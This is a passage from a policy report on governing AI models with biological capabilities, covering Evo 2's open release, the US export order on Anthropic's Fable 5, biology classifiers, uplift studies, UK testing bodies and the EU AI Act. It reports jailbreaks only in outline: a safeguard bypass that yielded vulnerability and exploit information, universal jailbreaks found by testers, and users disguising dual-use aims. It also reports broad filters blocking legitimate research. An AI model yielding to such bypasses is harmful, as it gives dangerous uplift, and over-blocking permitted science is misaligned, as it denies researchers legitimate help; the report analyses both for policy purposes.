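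Open release also seems fairer to laboratories with little money, although Evo 2 needs so much computing power that some of them could not run it. An API would serve those laboratories better, because the host supplies the computers and the user needs less technical skill. But the host then has to decide which users are legitimate. Several people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about scientists at new or poor institutions, particularly in the Global South, who may lack the usual signs of legitimacy. One wanted a person, not just software, to make these decisions. An open download avoids this problem because nobody has to approve the user.

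Vaccine research is the hardest case. A model that predicts how an emerging virus will spread, or how deadly it will be, can help scientists prepare for it, but the same predictions could help someone design a worse variant. Evo 2 is a weak example for either side of this argument because Arc removed the relevant viruses from its training data. Both proposals would put the tightest restrictions on the models that would help vaccine designers most. The outbreak exception in the data levels helps only once people are falling ill, and vaccine designers want to start before then. They need quick approval, which depends on having enough staff to read the applications.

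Safeguards could also stop misuse after a model is released. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that turning a design on a computer into a working virus takes several steps. Each step is a chance to intervene, which is a fair argument for leaving low-risk models open. The argument is weaker for high-risk models while DNA screening still has gaps.

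### What an academic developer has to gain

Scientists who release a model openly get a clear reward. A year after the launch, Arc reported more than 200 citations of the Evo 2 preprint, over 88,000 downloads from the code-sharing site GitHub and over 100,000 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The training data had more than 48,000 downloads. Universities and funders understand numbers like these, but nobody keeps a comparable count of the people to whom a developer prudently refused access.

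Publishers add to the pressure for openness. According to Carter and Butchello, most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available. At its government sponsor's request, one US national laboratory withheld a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and then found that very few journals would publish the results. Microsoft had the money to get around this problem with its DNA screening study, but most academics would have to negotiate with an editor and might not succeed.

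Running a service that controls access to a model also costs money. It needs computers, lawyers, software maintenance and someone to answer applications for years after the grant has ended and the student who built the model has left. Grants seldom cover these costs. Academics can avoid them by posting the weights online, which is the cheapest way to share a model but gives them no control over who uses it.

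Unlike a typical academic developer, however, Arc had Nvidia as a partner and was already running a website for Evo 2, so the cost of an API can't explain why it also gave away the weights. Brixi and colleagues say the reason was open science, so that other researchers can examine, reproduce and extend the work. Nvidia may also have had a commercial interest. It built Evo 2 into its own software for biologists, and a popular model that needs a lot of computing helps it sell chips.

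There is little sign that national competition drove the decisions about Evo 2's release. Arc's launch statement calls Evo 2 the largest AI model in biology, but this compares it with other models rather than other countries. In the same statement, Nvidia's director of digital biology says the release gives "scientists around the world" a new partner. National ambition could still affect the next such model indirectly, because a federal agency that funds one and wants to show results will find models easier to count than precautions.

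Funders could change these incentives fairly cheaply. Carter and Butchello recommend that they offer free or inexpensive computing to developers who manage access properly, so that doing so no longer costs more than posting the weights. The Genesis Mission's model gateway could host risky biological models on the same terms. But some interviewees warned that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that researchers might hesitate to identify themselves if they feared they could lose funding because of their interests. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, has promised a platform with broad access. Those users may trust it more readily, but the coalition has committed only to sharing its own tools.

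## Claude Fable 5: an export order and the limits on biology questions

Unlike the Arc Institute with Evo 2, Anthropic does not release its Claude models for download, so it can change what they answer, or switch them off, within hours. When it launched Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, in June 2026, it blocked nearly all biology questions. Three days later it withdrew the model after the US government barred foreigners from using it. The administration wanted American AI to win, but it had used export law to deal with a cybersecurity flaw and held back one of the country's leading models.

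### Launched on Tuesday, withdrawn by Friday

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's document on the model and its tests, presents Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards against high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers were therefore annoyed to learn that it passed some questions about biology, chemistry and security to an older model.

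A week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order under which the government would vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary (Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*).

On 11 June Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, warned the administration about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Jassy was answering a request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico. Officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on three calls that they had misunderstood the problem.

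That same Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei in a letter that Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and that it could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The wording comes from Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

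The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's older models stayed available. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

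### What the government explained

No public government document appears to set out the reasons for the order. Lutnick gave none in his letter, although he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology if an adversary's military could use it for intelligence. Dasgupta (2026), in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

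Unnamed officials gave more detail. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Others complained to Axios that the company had released Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it. They also accused Anthropic of knowing that someone might bypass the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. These complaints concern the company's conduct at least as much as the model's danger, so the order may have been partly a response to a broken relationship.

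Most of what is publicly known about the flaw comes from Anthropic, which says that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities its filters should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested less capable models, including some of its own and a Chinese one, and reported that they could do the same things. Biology does not come up in any of these accounts.

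Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but more than 100 security experts and technology executives supported it and asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding software flaws. That supports Anthropic's general point, but outsiders who have not seen Amazon's report cannot judge how serious this particular bypass was.

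### A nationality rule for a software flaw

A bypass works the same way for users of any nationality. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5, flaw included, but required Anthropic to obtain a licence before a German hospital could use it to look for vulnerabilities in its own software. The order protected the public from the flaw only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so shut out everyone. If it had been able to sort them, it could have obeyed the letter and left the flaw open to every American.

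Nationality is somewhat relevant to the danger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Keeping advanced models away from those programmes makes sense. But a scientist's citizenship is poor evidence that she works for such a programme, and a foreign intelligence service could use an American's account.

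The order also applied inside the United States. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent residents normally don't count as "foreign persons" under the law, so a researcher with a green card could have kept her access while a colleague on a student visa lost it.

The July 2026 research policy would let the Ohio team with the influenza model employ a Chinese citizen, but the export order restricted her because of her citizenship, even though she worked in Ohio. A French or Indian colleague would have faced the same restriction, because the letter did not single out hostile countries.

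Blocking her login would not have been enough. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the controls can extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that send a foreign employee's requests to the model. If the team used a shared AI agent to plan everyone's experiments, the team would have had to keep her requests from reaching Fable 5, stop using the model or wait for a licence. NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research, would not have helped, because it does not cover a company's proprietary model. The university could publish its results openly but would still have to keep the model from some of the researchers who produced them.

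The damage to laboratories was probably small. Scientists had used Fable 5 for only three days, and the shutdown affected all-American and mixed-nationality teams equally. Biologists lost less than most, since the filters already sent nearly all their biology questions to another model. The order did create an awkward problem at Anthropic, though, because it covered the company's foreign employees, and any who worked on the safeguards would have needed a licence to test a fix on the model.

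### Why officials used export law

The administration had few alternatives that would have worked by Friday night. Vetting under the executive order was voluntary, Congress had not given any agency general authority to recall an AI model, and Anthropic had declined to withdraw this one. Export law let a cabinet secretary impose a binding rule by letter, effective immediately and backed by penalties. An official who believed that attackers were about to exploit the flaw could reasonably have chosen to use export law even though it fit the situation poorly.

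Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its statement on 12 June, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had also warned in 2023 that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) could be a matter of "life or death", which made it difficult for the company to treat the officials' alarm as absurd.

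Commerce could have acted on Friday and still published a short account the following week, without the technical details that would help an attacker, so the need for speed does not explain its silence afterwards. Other developers would then have known what kind of flaw might lead to another order. National Law Review calls this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier AI model on national security grounds, so they had no earlier case to consult.

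No official account gives commercial competition with China as the reason for the order. The administration was willing to impose considerable costs on Anthropic, a leading American company that Business Standard reports was worth more than $900 billion and had just filed confidentially to go public. The appeals to competitiveness came from the order's opponents. The security experts warned that it took the best tools from people who defend computer networks, while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Business Standard that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

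Those arguments may have helped end the controls, but the documented sequence is that Anthropic repaired the flaw, Commerce completed its review, and the controls ended.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers rated highly the safeguards that were in place when the government restricted the model. The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful when users regained access.

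The company published four commitments on the day the controls ended:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access, so that they can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
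- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help write a voluntary standard for security and testing across the industry.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and does not call them conditions for lifting the controls. They may have been conditions in practice, since the company made them while the government was deciding whether to let it resume business abroad.

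Like other voluntary pledges, the arrangement creates no public duty that a court could enforce. It would improve safety review, since officials could find a flaw before the model's release, but it would do less for public accountability because none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the government testers' findings.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. An agreed scale would have given both sides common criteria for their dispute in June, although the companies writing it have an interest in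 low scores.

### How the biology filters work

Anthropic, not the government, imposed the filters on biology. The company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When the biology classifier detects something it should block, the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model instead. At launch, Anthropic set the classifier to catch almost everything to do with biology, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

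Dual-use questions are hard to sort. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks every question about growing viruses or isolating toxins will stop both kinds of research, while one that allows them all depends on users being honest about their purpose.

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier, after rewriting the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulting experts and retraining the system. In the company's own tests, the change cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. It mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5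 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Little had changed for working virologists. The 85 percent figure measures convenience, not how many dangerous requests the new classifier catches, though Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research.

### Two studies of what novices can do

Anthropic justifies the filters with its own assessments, which concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, known as uplift. Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift in people with little biological training, and their results seem at first to disagree.

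*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the workflow, achieved by 5.2 percent of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 percent of the internet group (about five). The difference was not statistically significant.

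With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate handicap) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

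*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for tasks done on a computer. Novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had results on four of the sets from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of the models.

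The results are compatible if AI helps people more with finding and analyzing information than with handling cells and equipment. A correct answer does not give someone the manual skill to do an experiment or teach them to notice a contaminated culture.

Neither study tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which came out months later. The laboratory trial finished in August 2025 and appeared the following February, and by June Anthropic had released a far more capable model. Trials like this will usually describe models that developers have already replaced. The studies also tested novices, while Anthropic also worries about sophisticated actors, who may already have the laboratory skills and need help with a harder scientific problem.

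In the computer-based study, nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This may be why Anthropic chose such a broad filter for Fable 5, but it could also mean that filters mostly inconvenience honest users. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need to test the 2026 filters against people trying to get past them.

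For current models, the public therefore depends mainly on the developers' own assessments. Anthropic's September release announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes tests of Mythos 5.1 that included attempts by experts to misuse it and an exercise with PhD-level biologists. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk level in the company's safety policy. The company kept the restrictions on research biology anyway.

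### Who gets past the filters

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professional scientists a version of the model with looser biology filters but the same other safeguards. The company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

| Date in 2026 | Fable, for general users | Mythos, for vetted users |
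|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Almost all biology questions go to a weaker model | Cybersecurity partners only |
| 7 August | Fable answers most everyday health and education questions, but not professional research questions | Anthropic promises access for biologists |
| 27 August | No change | The first life scientists have enrolled |
| September | Fable 5.1 still redirects research questions | Mythos 5.1 is available to a set of US organisations, including life scientists |

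Access to Mythos 5.1 could be very useful to drug researchers. Anthropic used the model to design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, a common first step in making a drug, and had two outside organisations test the results. Nearly half of the designs worked, while Anthropic says 10 to 15 percent is typical. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which can kill people. A scientist developing a treatment for Nipah would want this ability, but the general version of the model blocks such work because it counts as molecular design.

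OpenAI divides access by product as well as by user. It offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and has an access programme for biodefence. Its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services but does not cover GPT-Rosalind. To be admitted, an institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers its governance, biosafety and security. Anthropic says its own programme is open in principle to individuals as well as organisations, which could suit a small laboratory better. Both companies acknowledge that their ordinary filters get in the way of legitimate research.

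Vetting also has limits. In September Anthropic reported that requests were reaching Claude through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Some had disguised the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Such people might pass a credential check. A developer would have to review the project as well as the person, and continue to do so after granting access, because a single request can seem harmless even when the project is not. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* (2026) reports some scepticism about Anthropic's claims of possible weapons research.

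The same article, which carries reporting by Reuters, confirms that Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory. A spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, the company is expanding its own work in biology while deciding which outside biologists may use its strongest model. As with AlphaFold 3, a delay that protects the public could also help the developer's business.

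A milder restriction by nationality later applied to Mythos 5.1. When the model came out, only US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners. In September, a careful vaccine laboratory in Britain had to wait while American organisations began using it. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether this was for safety, for administrative convenience or to favour American science. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the next version as available to "vetted organizations".

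## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and AI Biosecurity Lab

When Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, Anthropic withheld it from the British government's safety testers and from British vaccine laboratories. The testers work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Britain is not home to any major AI developer. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The British government has tried to lead in safety instead.

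Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes this as an attempt to be an "honest broker" and stay relevant while the United States and China build the best models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wants Britain to lead the world "in AI safety and security". If a country competes on safety, leading should not conflict with being careful. That is largely true of testing models and developing vaccines, which build British expertise and cost British companies little. It is less true of rules that could delay a release, and Britain has no law on frontier AI (the most advanced models).

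### A new name and a narrower remit

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Greg Clark, who then chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said developers had agreed at the summit to submit new models for testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports the committee's 2024 finding that the institute had failed to get some developers' models before release.

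In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would now concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

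Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They seem to be right about dual-use science, because biological and chemical weapons remained among the institute's top priorities. But its remit narrowed to exclude some other harms, such as a medical model working worse for some ethnic groups.

Kyle said the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy", and he announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time. Days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. Competitiveness was therefore a documented motive for the new name, but security was an equally explicit one, and AISI kept its work on biology.

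### What AISI has told the public

The government published an AI for Science Strategy in November 2025. A month later, AISI issued its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of tests in fields including chemistry and biology.

The testers took minutes to find a general, or "universal", jailbreak on one generation of models and several hours on a later one, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they still found some way to bypass every system they tested. Several hours of work would not stop a determined attacker, though few attackers have the testers' skills.

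AISI also reported that models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The second finding is more worrying than the result of the laboratory trial of novices, which found no significant benefit. The results may differ because AI helps more with single tasks than with a long sequence of them.

AISI made no policy recommendations in the report, but it plans to publish regularly, which would let the public follow the general trend. Regular reports are less useful to anyone who wants to object to a particular release, because nothing obliges AISI to publish its results before a model comes out.

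### Testing by invitation

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on developers' goodwill, but they call it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

Narayan defends the arrangement by pointing to its results. In August 2026 he said that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that the United States was the only other country with such access. He told Sandle, in *Britain says it is open to AI regulation if voluntary safeguards fall short*, that he was interested in outcomes and would consider regulation if it became the better way to get them.

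One argument for voluntary testing is that a willing company lets testers in early, while it can still fix the problems they find. AISI's record supports this. Another is that a willing company may show testers more than a law would require, since a company under a legal duty has a reason to disclose only the minimum. This is plausible, but a law could set a minimum and still let companies disclose more.

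The system ran into trouble within weeks of Narayan's interview. In September Politico reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* repeats this account, which does not cite commercial rivalry as a reason. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything besides Mythos 5.1.

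Washington then reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

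AISI's access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies. A British access law might not have helped in September, because the companies would have been legally required to grant access while facing an American request to withhold it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, though some companies might then stay away.

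### What the Biosecurity Lab will do

In October 2026 the government announced a second institution, the AI Biosecurity Lab, and promised it £100 million. The announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced, calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation and gives it two initial tasks:

- detecting new biological threats earlier;
- speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures.

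As part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, the lab will work with the UK's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and work out how to regulate drugs designed with AI. The initiative has another £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

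Companies are providing much of the rest:

| Contributor | What it has promised the lab |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its biodefence programme |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, with access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research; it "will look to provide" access to Gemini and specialised science models |
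| Basecamp Research, a British AI and life sciences company | Its biological AI models and technical expertise |

A model credit is a prepaid right to use a company's models. Credits are valuable to a lab that would otherwise buy that computing, but the lab can't use them to pay a biologist or buy equipment. Credits may also cost the company that issues them much less than their face value.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says the lab also aims to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government promises less than this. It wants the lab to help "prevent" biological threats, but its announcement doesn't give the lab the power to set rules for releasing models or a role in reviewing dangerous experiments before they start.

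If a start-up in Cambridge trained a biological AI model on dangerous viruses and planned to post the weights online, the AI Biosecurity Lab could offer advice and might later use the model to look for treatments. AISI could test the model if the start-up agreed, but neither body could stop the release. The Commons business committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in British protection.

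The lab is still good evidence that safety and leadership can coincide. Early detection and better vaccines would limit the harm from an attack, an accident or a natural outbreak, and the same work could strengthen the country's life sciences industry. However, detection and treatment begin once a threat exists, so they reduce the damage from a dangerous release but not its likelihood.

The lab's vaccine research will probably include dual-use work, so somebody will have to review its projects and decide which results are safe to publish. British law on laboratory safety presumably covers the physical experiments, but the announcement does not specify who will review the computational work.

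### Who the lab answers to

The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, which the government hopes will let it recruit from industry and move quickly. Its scientific advisory committee will include members from academia, industry and the charitable sector, but the announcement defers the details. The announcement also does not specify who will appoint the lab's leaders, and it creates no duty to publish research, agreements with the companies or warnings about their models.

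If the lab uses every credit, OpenAI and Anthropic will have supplied two-thirds of its £300 million. That would be a scandal if the lab were a regulator, but it matters less because the lab has no say over what either company may sell, and because it has several competing suppliers and can survive the loss of one.

The lab's scientists will use these models on hard biological questions every day, so they may be among the first to notice when a model gives dangerous help. Reporting that publicly could embarrass a company whose credits the lab needs. Requiring them to report such findings to AISI, and to publish what is safe after a fixed period, would reduce the temptation to keep quiet.

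The US government, and not only the companies, could cut off the lab's access to its models. If it issued another order like the one on Fable 5, British scientists could lose the strongest American models, possibly during an outbreak. They might lose Gemini too, even though DeepMind is based in London.

Some of the people involved have ties to both government and industry. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. When he joined Anthropic, he also intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She was writing about ARIA, seven weeks before the lab's launch, so her letter is not evidence that Anthropic gained anything improper from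 the lab. But the question of conflicts of interest will arise whenever the lab chooses between suppliers, and published rules would make it easier to answer.

The same funding package gave AISI an extra £120 million for testing and research. This is the more direct gain for safety review because it uses public money to pay people to look for dangers in models before release. However, the funding doesn't give AISI access to a model if a company or the White House refuses it.

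### No frontier AI bill so far

Lawyers had expected the Labour government to introduce a dedicated AI bill. By mid-September 2026 it had not done so, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, although Parliament's human rights committee was calling for one.

Worry about growth is a plausible reason. In a House of Lords debate that June, a peer said that "the UK fears impeding growth" and that it points to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But the peer favoured regulation and was describing the government's motives from outside. Ministers may also hesitate to antagonise companies whose cooperation AISI needs, in which case relying on that cooperation would make the voluntary system harder to replace.

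In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

A week after the speech, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much weaker power to gather information after someone has lost control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Even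 on the broader reading, a clause in a cybersecurity bill is an awkward way to regulate biological risks.

On 18 November, the Commons business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

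The committee also thinks such rules would help growth. It argues that businesses will hesitate to use AI they don't trust, and that Britain could export its skill in testing. Some evidence supports the second argument, since ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, but it is less certain that they would pay for British testing.

At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under it, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. AISI had warned him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

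Burnham asked the companies to work with AISI and offered its expertise to other countries. His announcement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, included only one bill, on cybersecurity. He is therefore asking other governments to agree to independent checks that British law does not yet require.

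## The European Union: research exemptions, model rules and the Biotech Act

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a binding AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published the first full version in April 2021, and negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, according to the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

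The EU's AI Act exempts AI tools made only for scientific research, but it imposes duties on the companies behind the general-purpose models that scientists also use. The EU has since postponed other parts of the Act, partly to limit costs. It is also considering new biosecurity duties in the proposed Biotech Act, which is meant mainly to make European biotechnology more competitive.

### Where the research exemption ends

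The AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it reaches the market or enters service.

Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) gives the definitions that determine when the second exemption ends. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including by the developer itself. A developer can have duties under the Act even if it charges nothing.

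The exemption does not cover tools built for other purposes. Under the Act's preamble, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the law. A general-purpose model such as Claude therefore does not become exempt when a biologist uses it to plan an experiment.

The preamble justifies the exemption by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Competitiveness may have been part of the reason for supporting innovation, but freedom of science is an older principle and would apply even if Europe had no rivals.

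### One protein model, used privately and then released

Suppose a university team in Belgium trains a model that designs proteins, some of which could be toxic. If the model is used only for the university's own research, the AI Act does not apply, however dangerous the proteins might be. The team still has to obey EU laws on genetically modified microbes, workers' exposure to biological agents and exports of dual-use goods. None of those laws requires a general safety review of the model.

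The team then posts the weights online for anyone to use. The exclusion for unreleased work stops applying if this counts as placing the model on the market, which in EU law requires commercial activity but not payment. The exclusion for research tools probably stops applying too, since a model offered to everyone for any purpose is no longer only for research. A licence limited to research would give the team a better argument for staying outside the Act.

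| What happens to the model | Does the AI Act apply? | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| University scientists use it for their own research | No | None |
| The team releases it for research only | Unclear | Few or none |
| The team releases it to everyone for any purpose | Probably, if the release is commercial | Few or none |
| A company builds it into a medical diagnostic that needs outside approval | Yes | High-risk duties from August 2028 |

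Public release changes so little because most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, policing and border control but not the design of biological agents. The Commission can add new uses only within the areas already listed, so adding biology would require new legislation.

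The protein model is also unlikely to count as general-purpose. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2, the genome model, meets the first condition. Training its larger version took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, according to a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each nucleotide of training data. But it generates DNA, not language, images or video, so it would normally fail the second condition.

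Companies as well as universities can claim the exemption. A drug company could claim it for a model that its scientists use only in research, but the claim would weaken once the company used the same model to run a factory or treat patients.

### What developers of the most capable models must do

The strictest model rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The preamble includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks. Developers must:

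- test the model, including by attacking it as a misuser would;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and tampering;
- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that build on the model.

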